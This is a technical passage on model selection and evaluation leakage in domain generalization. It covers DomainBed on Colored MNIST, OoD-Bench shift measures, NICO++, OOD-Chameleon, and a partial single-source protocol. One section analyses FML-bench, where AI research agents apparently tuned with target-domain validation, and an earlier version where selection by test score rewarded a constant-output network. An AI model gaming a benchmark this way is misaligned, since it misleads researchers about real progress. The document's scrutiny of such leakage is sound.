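Colored MNIST shows how much the rule for choosing a model can matter. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The dataset has 25% of its labels flipped at random, so a classifier that reads the shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in every domain. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. DomainBed names the domains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, after how often colour disagrees with the label.

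A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 90%, 80% and 10%, an average of 60%. The table compares these two rules with the ERM and IRM results from the first version of the DomainBed study. Each column is a target domain, labelled with its rate of colour agreement.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Shape alone | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| – | Colour alone | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
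| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

With training-domain validation, ERM is close to the shape limit on two targets and almost always wrong on the third. Its average is 52.0%, about what guessing would score on a two-class problem. These results can be predicted from how often colour and shape agree with the label in the pooled sources. When the 10% domain is the target, the pooled sources match process A in the earlier digit example, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. A network that follows colour therefore has the highest validation accuracy and is selected,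 but it scores 10% on the target. When either of the other domains is the target, the 10% domain is among the sources. Colour then agrees with the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled data, which makes it nearly useless, so the selected network uses shape. The expected scores are 75%, 75% and 10%, which average 53.3%.

Leave-one-domain-out selection does even worse, probably because it leaves only one source to train on. When the 90% domain is the target, the sources are the 80% and 10% domains. A network trained on the 80% source does best by following colour, which gives it 10% accuracy on the other source. A network trained on the 10% source learns the reverse colour rule and gets 20% on the 80% source. A setting that trains well therefore averages 15%, while a setting so bad that the network learns nothing gets 50% and is selected. The final scores for this target and the next are indeed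 close to 50%. IRM can't help here, because with one source it has no second domain to compare. Its 2.1-point lead over ERM is also smaller than the roughly 3.5 points needed to show a difference with three repetitions and these error margins.

With oracle selection, IRM's lead over ERM grows to 11.7 points, nearly all from the 10% domain, where IRM gets 65.2% and ERM gets 30.0%. All three rules select from the same kind of random search, so IRM was already producing networks that relied mostly on shape. Training-domain validation rejected them because they scored lower on the source domains.

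IRM can find the stable feature on Colored MNIST, but it provides no way to tell from source data whether it has. Someone choosing a network to deploy without target labels would have picked the one that scores 10.1%.

### How much the rule matters on other datasets

Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM scores 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 68.9% with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out selection across several datasets and algorithms, but they caution that this doesn't make it the right rule. For ERM, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the drop from 67.0% to 63.8%. The next largest difference is on PACS, where ERM scores 85.7% with training-domain validation and 83.3% with leave-one-domain-out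 selection.

One domain can determine the overall ranking. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM falls 1.8 points behind ERM when Colored MNIST is excluded from the average.

Among the photographic datasets, Terra Incognita is the most sensitive to model selection. Oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy there from 47.2% to 52.7%, a gain of 5.5 points, while the best and worst of the nine methods differ by only 3.2 points under training-domain validation. On Office-Home, ERM scores slightly lower with oracle selection (67.1% against 67.5%), but the difference is within the error margins.

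Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that whoever proposes an algorithm should also specify how to select a model for it. An algorithm without a selection method is incomplete, though it may still be a useful step toward a complete one. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the target domain.

They also warn against comparing an oracle result with a baseline tuned another way. In their tables, CORAL with the oracle scores 52.6% on Terra Incognita, 5.4 points above ERM with training-domain validation. When both use the oracle, CORAL is 0.1 points behind ERM.

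### Scoring one model on several targets

An experimenter can follow training-domain validation exactly and still use information from the target domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (CVPR 2024) that DomainBed lets users change the range of hyperparameters to search. Someone could try many settings, narrow the range to those that do well on the target, and then run the official procedure. The procedure would use only source data to make the final choice, but it would be choosing among settings already selected for their performance on the target.

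Changing the range can also be legitimate. Yu and colleagues lowered the range for one of MMD's settings by a factor of ten because the method's training loss wasn't falling, and training loss contains no information about the target domain.

DomainBed selects a separate network for every target domain, so the hyperparameters can suit sketches in one run and photographs in the next. One remedy is to score each trained network on several target domains, so that a single set of hyperparameters has to work for all of them, as it would in a system deployed in many new places.

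Yu and colleagues measured the effect on DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ contains 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its six domains are backgrounds or conditions such as grass, water and dim light. They divided each dataset's domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as the accuracy with oracle selection minus the accuracy with training-domain validation, and varied how many test domains had to share a single oracle-selected setting.

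| Target domains | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Averaged over the four rows, leakage falls from 0.66 points to 0.35. The direction of the change was certain in advance. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy on target $k$ with setting $h$, then for any $K$ targets

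$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_h a_k(h),$$

because one setting for all the targets can't beat the best setting for each. What the experiment adds is the size of the reduction, and about half the leakage is still there with three targets. On grass, outdoor and water the remaining 0.72 points is as large as CORAL's published lead over ERM on PACS.

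Using multiple targets prevents an experimenter from fitting the peculiarities of one domain, but it doesn't help when the same information is useful on every target. If someone trained on the 90% domain of Colored MNIST and used the other two as targets, colour would average 45% on them and shape 75%, so the experimenter would still learn from the oracle that shape is the better feature. Yu and colleagues also measured only direct oracle selection, and it remains untested how much multiple targets reduce the subtler leakage through a narrowed search range.

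Holding out several target domains at once leaves less training data. With two targets among DomainNet's six domains, a network trains on four sources instead of five. The training pool shrinks by a fifth on average, from about 489,000 images to 391,000, and becomes less varied. The network's score is then no longer comparable with one from the standard protocol. On a four-domain dataset, two targets would leave only two sources, so Yu and colleagues kept one target at a time on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. Their new rankings differ considerably from the old ones, but they also switched to other pretrained weights, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of using several targets.

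They also train 12 networks per method and target split instead of 60, by drawing ten hyperparameter settings and rerunning the best one with two more seeds. Because the reruns don't repeat the search, the error margins, unlike DomainBed's, don't include the variation from drawing different settings.

### AI agents that tune against a benchmark

Twenty queries is a modest number for a person, and an AI research agent can make far more. Such an agent is a program that uses a language model to propose a change to training code, runs the code, reads the result and tries again. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine learning tasks, two of which use DomainBed. In those two, the agents start from ERM on Colored MNIST or Office-Home and try to raise accuracy on unseen domains. Each agent gets three runs of 100 attempts.

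On Colored MNIST, the agents trained on the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label and were tested on the one where it usually disagrees. ERM scored 28.7%. The agents' average gains over ERM ranged from 6.7 to 24.5 points, and individual runs varied greatly. The best run, by the evolutionary search program OpenEvolve, gained 45.4 points and reached 74.1% accuracy, close to the limit for a classifier that uses only shape.

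Between attempts, an agent sees only validation results. After the agent has used all its attempts, the framework takes the code with the best validation result and tests it once on data the agent has never seen. Whether this keeps model selection separate from the test domain depends on which domain the validation data comes from, and the paper doesn't specify this for the DomainBed tasks.

The results suggest that the validation data came from the target domain. If it came from the two source domains, switching from colour to shape as the basis for prediction would lower the validation score from about 85% to 75%, and the framework would reject the change. None of DomainBed's nine methods scored above 10.5% on this target with source validation. Even the ERM baseline of 28.7% is closer to DomainBed's oracle result for ERM, 30.0%, than to its 10.0% with source validation.

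Zou and colleagues also report how far the gains on validation data differed from the gains on test data. For AIRA, a tree-search agent, the average difference was 0.0074 over nine tasks including Colored MNIST, on a scale where 0.01 is one point of accuracy. With three runs per task, the differences add up to about 0.20 over 27 runs. AIRA's best Colored MNIST run gained 0.408 on the test data, so even if it accounted for the entire 0.20, it must have gained at least 0.20, or 20 points, on the validation data. A network that switches from using colour to using shape could hardly gain that much on source data.

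So the validation examples probably came from the target domain or from data made to resemble it. In that case the agents made up to 100 oracle queries per run, five times DomainBed's allowance, and could use each result to guide the next attempt, whereas DomainBed draws its 20 settings at random. Testing on new images protects against overfitting to particular validation images, but an agent could still learn from the queries that colour is misleading in this domain, which a domain generalization method is supposed to work out without target data. The comparison between agents can still be fair, since all six had the same access, but the 74.1% isn't evidence that an agent discovered a better domain generalization method.

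The Office-Home task's ERM baseline is 86.3%, while DomainBed's ERM gets 67.5% with the same backbone. Including held-out images from the source domains in the average could raise the baseline this much, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The agents gained at most 1.4 points on average.

An earlier version, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), had a more obvious problem. It took the best test result over all attempts in a run, then the best of three runs, again by test result. With 100 attempts per run, this amounts to oracle selection from up to 300 candidates. On Colored MNIST, two agents raised the score from 22.54% to exactly 50.36%. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so the most likely explanation for the identical scores is that both agents produced a network that gives every image the same answer. Selection on the test data would count that failure as a gain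 of 28 points.

### Signs that the target influenced tuning

A published paper rarely states outright that its authors tuned on the target. Some details should make a reader suspicious:

- *The paper names no selection rule*, or it says only that the authors "selected the best model". "Leave-one-domain-out" is no answer unless it clearly refers to selection.
- *The score comes from the peak of a curve of target accuracy during training.* That is one oracle query for every checkpoint on the curve.
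- *Hyperparameters differ between targets without a stated search.* Different values are fine if source validation chose them, and the paper should then report the range and the number of draws.
- *The search range is narrow and has no explanation.* The experimenter may have found it by looking at target accuracy. A range taken from an earlier paper on the same targets can carry the same information.
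- *An ablation table reports target accuracy, and its best row becomes the final method.* The authors have then selected the design on the target even if they selected the checkpoint properly.
- *The baseline comes from a table with a different selection rule.* On Terra Incognita this alone can be worth more than five points.
- *The Colored MNIST average is far above 53% with supposed training-domain validation.* Source accuracy favours colour when the 10% domain is the target, so a high average needs another explanation. The method may have a built-in preference for shape, in which case the paper should state that assumption. Otherwise, the likeliest explanation is that somebody looked at the target.

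## Measuring the kind of shift in a dataset with OoD-Bench

With oracle selection, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST but averaged lower than ERM on the other six DomainBed datasets. Ye and colleagues argue that results like this happen because datasets contain different kinds of shift. They call the appearance of new features *diversity shift*, as when a network trained on photographs from PACS is tested on drawings made of pen strokes. *Correlation shift* is their term for a change in what familiar features predict. In Colored MNIST, the test digits are red and green like the training digits, but the relationship between colour and class changes. OoD-Bench provides a method for estimating both shifts in a labelled dataset and compares algorithms on datasets of each kind.

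### The causal picture and the two formulas

Ye and colleagues assume that every image depends on two sets of features. The features in $\mathcal{Z}_1$, such as an airplane's shape, determine the label. They occur in both the training and the test environment and have the same relation to the label in both, which makes generalization possible. The features in $\mathcal{Z}_2$, such as the airplane's colour or whether it is in the air, affect the image but not the label, and they make generalization difficult.

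Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and test environments, $z$ a value of the $\mathcal{Z}_2$ features, and $y$ a class from the set of classes $\mathcal{Y}$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two environments, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$, and let $\mathcal{T}$ contain the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

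$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} |p(y\mid z) - q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

$D_{\text{div}}$ adds up the probability of the features that one environment has and the other lacks. $D_{\text{cor}}$ compares how likely each class is in training and at test, given each feature the two environments share. Its square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The formulas assume that each class is as common in training as at test, and Ye and colleagues reweight the examples when it isn't.

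### Working the formulas by hand

Take a dataset of red and green digits in two equally common classes, with half the digits red in both environments. Suppose colour agrees with the class with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test. The integral becomes a sum over two colours. Each colour has probability 0.5 in both environments, so the square root is 0.5. Given a colour, the probability of the class that agrees with it goes from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability of the other class goes from 0.9 to 0.1. The two differences add up to 1.6, so

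$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 1.6) = 0.8.$$

When colours and classes are balanced, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is the difference between the two agreement probabilities. Ye and colleagues ran their estimator on five such datasets, each with an agreement probability of 0.1 in training.

| Agreement at test | $D_{\text{cor}}$ by hand | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
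| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The estimates are in the right order but 10 to 20% too low. This comparison depends on the meaning of the paper's parameter $\rho$, which Ye and colleagues call a correlation coefficient. In the table, $\rho$ is the probability that colour agrees with the class. Treating it as the probability of disagreement gives the same results. If $\rho$ were a true correlation coefficient, the agreement probability would be $(1+\rho)/2$, and the first four hand-calculated values would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All four estimates are far above those, so $\rho$ is very likely a probability.

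Now suppose every test digit is blue and no training digit is. Red, green and blue each occur in only one environment, so

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1,$$

and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0 because the environments share no colours. The estimates were 0.93 and 0.00.

Older measures of the distance between datasets give a single number, which can't separate these cases. As agreement at test rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the earth mover's distance rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. NI, an index designed for such shifts, rose more, from 0.39 to 1.40, but it also reached 10.76 when the digits turned blue, so a high value doesn't identify the kind of shift.

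Mixed cases show a weakness in the definition. The earlier example, with agreement of 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test, becomes a mixed case if a random share $b$ of the test digits turns blue. For $b$ below 1, $D_{\text{div}} = b/2$ and $D_{\text{cor}} = 0.8\sqrt{1-b}$. With half the test digits blue, the values are 0.25 and 0.57. With 99% blue, they are about 0.50 and 0.08. When the last red and green test digits also turn blue, $D_{\text{div}}$ jumps from 0.50 to 1, because red and green are now features that only the training data contain. A handful of images can therefore double the measured diversity shift, and any practical estimate depends on how rare a feature must be to count as absent.

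### How the estimator works

With real photographs nobody can list the features, so the estimator has to find them.

1. *Train a network to tell the environments apart.* One part of the network turns an image into eight numbers. Another part takes those numbers and the image's label and predicts which environment the image came from. It needs the label because in the two-colour dataset red digits are equally common in both environments, and only the combination of colour and class gives the environment away. The network is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, or a small fully connected network for the coloured digits. It trains for 2,000 steps on batches that balance environments and classes, and the experimenter keeps the version that best identifies the environment on held-out images.

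2. *Estimate densities.* The estimator collects the eight numbers for every image and rescales them to mean 0 and variance 1. It then uses kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. This gives a density $\hat p$ for training, $\hat q$ for test, $\hat w$ for the two pooled, and a separate density for every class in each environment.

3. *Split the features into shared and unshared.* The estimator draws 10,000 points from $\hat w$. A point is unshared if $\hat p$ or $\hat q$ is below $10^{-12}$ there, and shared if both are above $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

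4. *Approximate the integrals by Monte Carlo.* For diversity shift, the estimator sums $|\hat p - \hat q|/\hat w$ over the unshared points and divides by twice the number of draws. Dividing by $\hat w$ corrects for having drawn more points where the data are dense. For correlation shift, it does the same with the second formula, and uses Bayes' theorem to get $p(y\mid z)$ from the class densities.

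The network learns whatever features differ between environments, whether or not they determine the label. Ye and colleagues assume that label-determining features are present in both environments and predict the same classes in both, so these features should not affect the estimate. If that assumption fails, for instance because two hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the estimator will count the difference as correlation shift.

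The procedure also needs labelled test data, so it can describe a benchmark, but a hospital can't use it to prepare for patients it hasn't seen. An experimenter who uses the estimated shift for a target domain to choose an algorithm for that domain has let target information into model selection.

### What it finds, and where it fails

The table gives the estimates for the main datasets, averaged over five runs. The last column gives values calculated by hand from the formula for the three datasets in which Ye and colleagues set the spurious correlation themselves.

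| Dataset | $D_{\text{div}}$ | $D_{\text{cor}}$ | $D_{\text{cor}}$ by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five hospitals) | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | – |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.75 |
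| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.44 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | – |

The CelebA task here is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. In training, 94% of the blond people are women and 94% of the others are men, while the test set is balanced. The NICO task is to tell animals from vehicles. In training, about 96% of the images taken in forests or on grass show animals, and about 96% of those on snow or beaches show vehicles. In the test set, 90% of the images have the opposite pairing.

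Most datasets fall clearly on one side, which supports the basic idea, but the estimated sizes of the shifts are much less reliable. NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three when calculated by hand, yet the estimator ranks it smallest. The hand calculation treats the setting as the only spurious feature, but that can hardly explain a factor of more than three. One likely cause is the small sample, since NICO's test environment has only 400 images. The cut-offs may also contribute. A point counts toward neither measure if the lower of its two densities lies between $10^{-12}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$. In eight dimensions a standard normal distribution peaks at only $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$, so if the features spread out like that, nearly all of them would be excluded from the correlation estimate. Features in tight clusters, as one would expect from coloured digits, have much higher densities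 and would be kept.

Camelyon17's estimate of 1.07 is above the maximum of 1, and its margin of 0.80 means the shift could be slight or total. Using EfficientNet instead of ResNet-18 produced a value of 2.68 in one PACS run. The estimated densities integrate to 1, so the exact integral computed from them could not exceed 1 either. The excess must come from the Monte Carlo step, where a few points with a tiny $\hat w$ can get very large weights.

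The choice of network also matters more than Ye and colleagues conclude. On Colored MNIST, the correlation estimates average 0.79 with their smallest network and 0.64 with ResNet-18. They report no significant difference, based on a t-test with a p-value of 0.66. Pooling the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero, reproduces that p-value but hides the difference between networks. A test on the correlation estimates alone gives a p-value below 0.001.

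The most surprising result is for ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet whose pictures look just like the originals. Its estimated correlation shift, 0.49, is larger than CelebA's. Ye and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks do worse on it. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images in each of its 1,000 classes, so each class density on the test side is estimated from about ten points. The formula takes absolute values, so chance differences between these rough estimates can't cancel out, and they may account for much of the measured shift.

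Ye and colleagues also caution that neither measure indicates how difficult a dataset is. ERM gets 94.7% on Camelyon17 and 63.3% on Office-Home, although Office-Home's estimated shift is much smaller. Office-Home has 65 classes, while Camelyon17 has two.

If a dataset has labels for its likely spurious feature, such as hospital or background, counting examples is safer than using OoD-Bench's estimator. Two tables of counts by class and feature value, one for the training data and one for the test data, are enough to compute both diversity shift and correlation shift for that feature.

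### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets where diversity shift dominates and three where correlation shift dominates. They used DomainBed's search of 20 settings, repeated three times, and ResNet-18 on every dataset except Colored MNIST. The table shows ERM and five of the other algorithms.

| Dataset | ERM | RSC | MMD | VREx | GroupDRO | IRM |
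|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity shift* | | | | | | |
| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 81.1 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 62.9 ± 0.4 | 63.8 ± 0.1 | 63.5 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 63.0 ± 0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 36.8 ± 1.1 | 42.0 ± 1.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
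| *Correlation shift* | | | | | | |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 60.2 ± 2.4 |
| CelebA | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 1.2 |
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 74.3 ± 1.9 | 68.9 ± 1.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |

To rank the algorithms, Ye and colleagues give each one +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is within it. They then add up the scores. RSC and MMD lead on the diversity datasets with +2 each, but both score −1 on the correlation datasets. VREx and GroupDRO lead on the correlation datasets with +1 each, but both score −1 on the diversity datasets. No algorithm has a positive score on both. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every algorithm on both kinds of shift.

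The scoring rule is fragile because it uses ERM's error bar but not the other algorithm's. On PACS, ERM's error bar is 0.0, so CORAL gets a full point for scoring 81.6 ± 0.6 against ERM's 81.5, and MMD gets one for a lead of 0.2. Each of these wins counts as much as MMD's loss of 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita. MMD can therefore share first place on the diversity datasets even though its average accuracy on them is 0.8 percentage points below ERM's.

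The scores change considerably if a difference counts only when it exceeds about 2.8 times its standard error, the t-test threshold used earlier for DomainBed.

| Algorithm | Diversity: published | Diversity: t-test | Correlation: published | Correlation: t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| VREx | −1 | 0 or +1 | +1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 or +1 |
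| IRM | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Two of the entries are uncertain because the rounded figures are too close to the threshold. MMD changes from an algorithm for diversity shift to one for correlation shift. VREx might come out ahead on both kinds of shift, but only because of a 0.3-point lead on PACS. These changes support Ye and colleagues' warning that the ranking score doesn't establish that one algorithm is definitely better than another.

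All the positive scores for correlation shift in the t-test column come from Colored MNIST. IRM doubles ERM's accuracy there, but on CelebA and NICO it is within chance of ERM. GroupDRO's published win is for 32.5% on a two-class problem, where flipping a coin would get 50%. Without Colored MNIST, ERM averages 79.7% over the two photographic datasets, VREx 79.4% and GroupDRO 79.3%. The highest average belongs to RSC, with 80.1%, which was supposed to be weak on this kind of shift. (It is best to work from the individual scores, since the published averages for five algorithms on the correlation datasets don't match their rows. MLDG's, for example, is 56.6% and should be 61.6%.)

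Model selection also differs between the groups. Ye and colleagues used training-domain validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, a validation set from a third distribution for Camelyon17 and NICO, and oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA. They chose the oracle because selecting by source accuracy can favour models that rely on the spurious feature, as in the earlier Colored MNIST example. The algorithms that won by large margins on these two datasets therefore had settings chosen with labelled target data.

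A side experiment gives some independent support for the distinction. Ye and colleagues trained four algorithms on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2. ERM scored 32.4 ± 0.2%, CORAL 31.9 ± 0.5%, SagNet 31.0 ± 0.5% and RSC 28.3 ± 1.4%. RSC, the best algorithm on the diversity datasets, did worst here, and its deficit is just large enough to pass the t-test. CORAL's result is little evidence either way, because CORAL matches features across sources and ImageNet was the only source.

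Still, the benchmark doesn't show that some algorithms handle correlation shift well in general, because the evidence comes from one toy dataset.

### NICO++ and a different pair of measures

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger successor to NICO and proposed another way to measure shift. The full NICO++ dataset has about 232,400 photographs in 80 classes, which makes it much larger than the version Yu and colleagues used. Each class has ten domains of its own and ten that all classes share, so an experimenter can train a network on six of the shared domains and test it on the other four.

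The *covariate shift* metric measures how much the images change between environments, regardless of labels. In the ideal case it equals half the area between the two environments' image densities. Estimating it involves training two networks together to disagree as much as possible on one environment and as little as possible on the other. The *concept shift* metric is the share of images that would get a different label under the test environment's labelling rule than under the training environment's. It has a lower and a higher value because the share can differ between the two environments' images.

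| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift | OoD-Bench $D_{\text{div}}$ | OoD-Bench $D_{\text{cor}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 to 0.537 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 to 0.612 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 to 0.505 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 to 0.192 | – | – |

On PACS, Ye and colleagues find no change in what shared features predict, while Zhang and colleagues find that the labelling rule changes for about half the images. These results seem to conflict because of how Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rules. The true rules are unknown, so they train one classifier on the source domains and another on the target domains and treat these as the rules. If the classifier trained on photographs mistakes a sketched giraffe for a horse, the mistake counts as concept shift, even though people use the word "giraffe" in the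 same way for photographs and sketches. Their concept shift is thus closer to a measure of how badly ordinary networks transfer between the domains, and it includes most of what Ye and colleagues would call diversity shift.

This matters for a bound that Zhang and colleagues prove. For any classifier,

$$\text{test error} \;\ge\; \text{concept shift (higher value)} - \text{covariate shift} - \text{training error}.$$

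With the PACS estimates, a network that fits its training data perfectly would have a test error of at least 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212, or an accuracy of at most 79%. These estimates come from splits with two source and two target domains, and this limit would vary with the split. But *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* reports that ERM averaged 90.7% on one such split, the earlier example with art and sketches as sources. The theorem holds for the true labelling rules, and the trained classifiers are a poor substitute for them.

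Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark combines large covariate shift with small concept shift, since the images should look different while the labels keep the same meaning. NICO++ does best on both of their measures, and the later version of the paper, *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), reaches the same result for nine datasets. Because of how they estimate concept shift, a low value also means that ordinary training already transfers well.

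The scores fit that reading. ERM with ResNet-50, trained on the grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim domains, averages 77.6% on the other four. A network trained on data from the target domains gets 85.5%, so a better method could gain at most about eight points. SWAD improves on ERM by 1.9 points and CORAL by 1.6, while IRM scores 9.2 points below ERM.

Scores are more stable on NICO++ than on PACS. ERM's standard deviation across random seeds is 0.10 points, compared with 0.82 on PACS, and selecting the model with target data raises its score by 0.39 points, compared with 2.66. A lead of 1.9 points is therefore much stronger evidence on NICO++ that one method is better than another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to the low concept shift of NICO++, but the size of the dataset may explain as much. DomainNet has the highest concept shift in the table and more than twice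 as many images as NICO++, and selecting with target data raises ERM's score on it by only 0.46 points.

### Choosing an algorithm from the measurements

If the best algorithm depends on the shift, one could measure the shift first and then choose the algorithm. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to make that choice. It picks from five options: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling (repeating examples from small groups), undersampling (discarding examples from large groups), and logits adjustment, which makes the classifier leave a wider margin around small groups. A group is a combination of class and attribute, such as men with black hair.

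They built the training data for this selector as follows:

1. Resample CelebA into 720 small datasets of 200 to 1,000 images, with different class labels, spurious attributes and degrees of imbalance.
2. Describe each dataset by a few numbers. These include its size, how often class and attribute agree, how unbalanced the classes and attributes are, and how easily a pretrained network can pick up the attribute compared with the class.
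3. Train a model on each dataset with all five algorithms and record the error on the worst group in a balanced test set.
4. Mark an algorithm as suitable if its error is within five points of the best.
5. Train the selector on 80% of the datasets to predict the suitable algorithms from the description alone.

Because the test set is always balanced, the training data are enough to describe the shift. If the attribute is evenly split, OoD-Bench's correlation shift is the absolute difference between 0.5 and the rate at which the attribute agrees with the label.

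On the remaining CelebA datasets, the selector chose a suitable algorithm 75.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for random choice. The table gives the average worst-group error for simple classifiers on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. MetaShift, which was not in the selector's training data, is a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors.

| Choice of algorithm | CelebA | MetaShift |
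|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| Selector | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| Best algorithm for every dataset | 44.9 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from undersampling, which needs no selector. Choosing an algorithm for each dataset adds 2.1 points on CelebA and 1.1 on MetaShift, less than half of what always choosing the best one would add. The gain was smaller on datasets drawn from Office-Home, where the error was 17.9%, compared with 18.2% for the algorithm that had done best overall on the CelebA datasets.

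Jiang and Teney also trained a decision tree with human-readable rules, which did almost as well. It selects undersampling when the shift is severe and there is enough data to discard some, logits adjustment when the shift is large and data are scarce, and ERM or oversampling when the shift is mild. The selector can work without attribute labels. When Jiang and Teney inferred the attributes by clustering image features, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.2% on CelebA and rose from 80.6% to 83.4% on MetaShift.

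The method covers only part of the problem that Ye and colleagues describe. It handles two classes and two attribute values, and the test data contain the same attributes as the training data in different proportions. Even the Office-Home datasets mix two styles in both training and test. The description can't indicate that a style is missing from the training data, so the selector can't help with a leave-one-domain-out test on PACS, where by OoD-Bench's estimate all the measured shift is diversity shift.

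## Running a single-source test

Single-source tests reflect a common situation, such as that of a hospital that may have scans only from its own machines. Because data from one domain can't be used to learn how other domains will differ, most methods for this setting create extra training images by altering the ones they have. The strength of a high score as evidence of robustness then depends largely on how the researchers chose the alterations.

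The test has three common forms, which use handwritten digits, multi-domain datasets such as PACS, and altered versions of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### The digits protocol

1. *Train on MNIST.* The experimenter takes the first 10,000 training images, resizes them to 32 × 32 pixels and converts them from grey to three colour channels to match the other collections. The network is a small convolutional one.
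2. *Select on MNIST.* Only other MNIST images may guide tuning.
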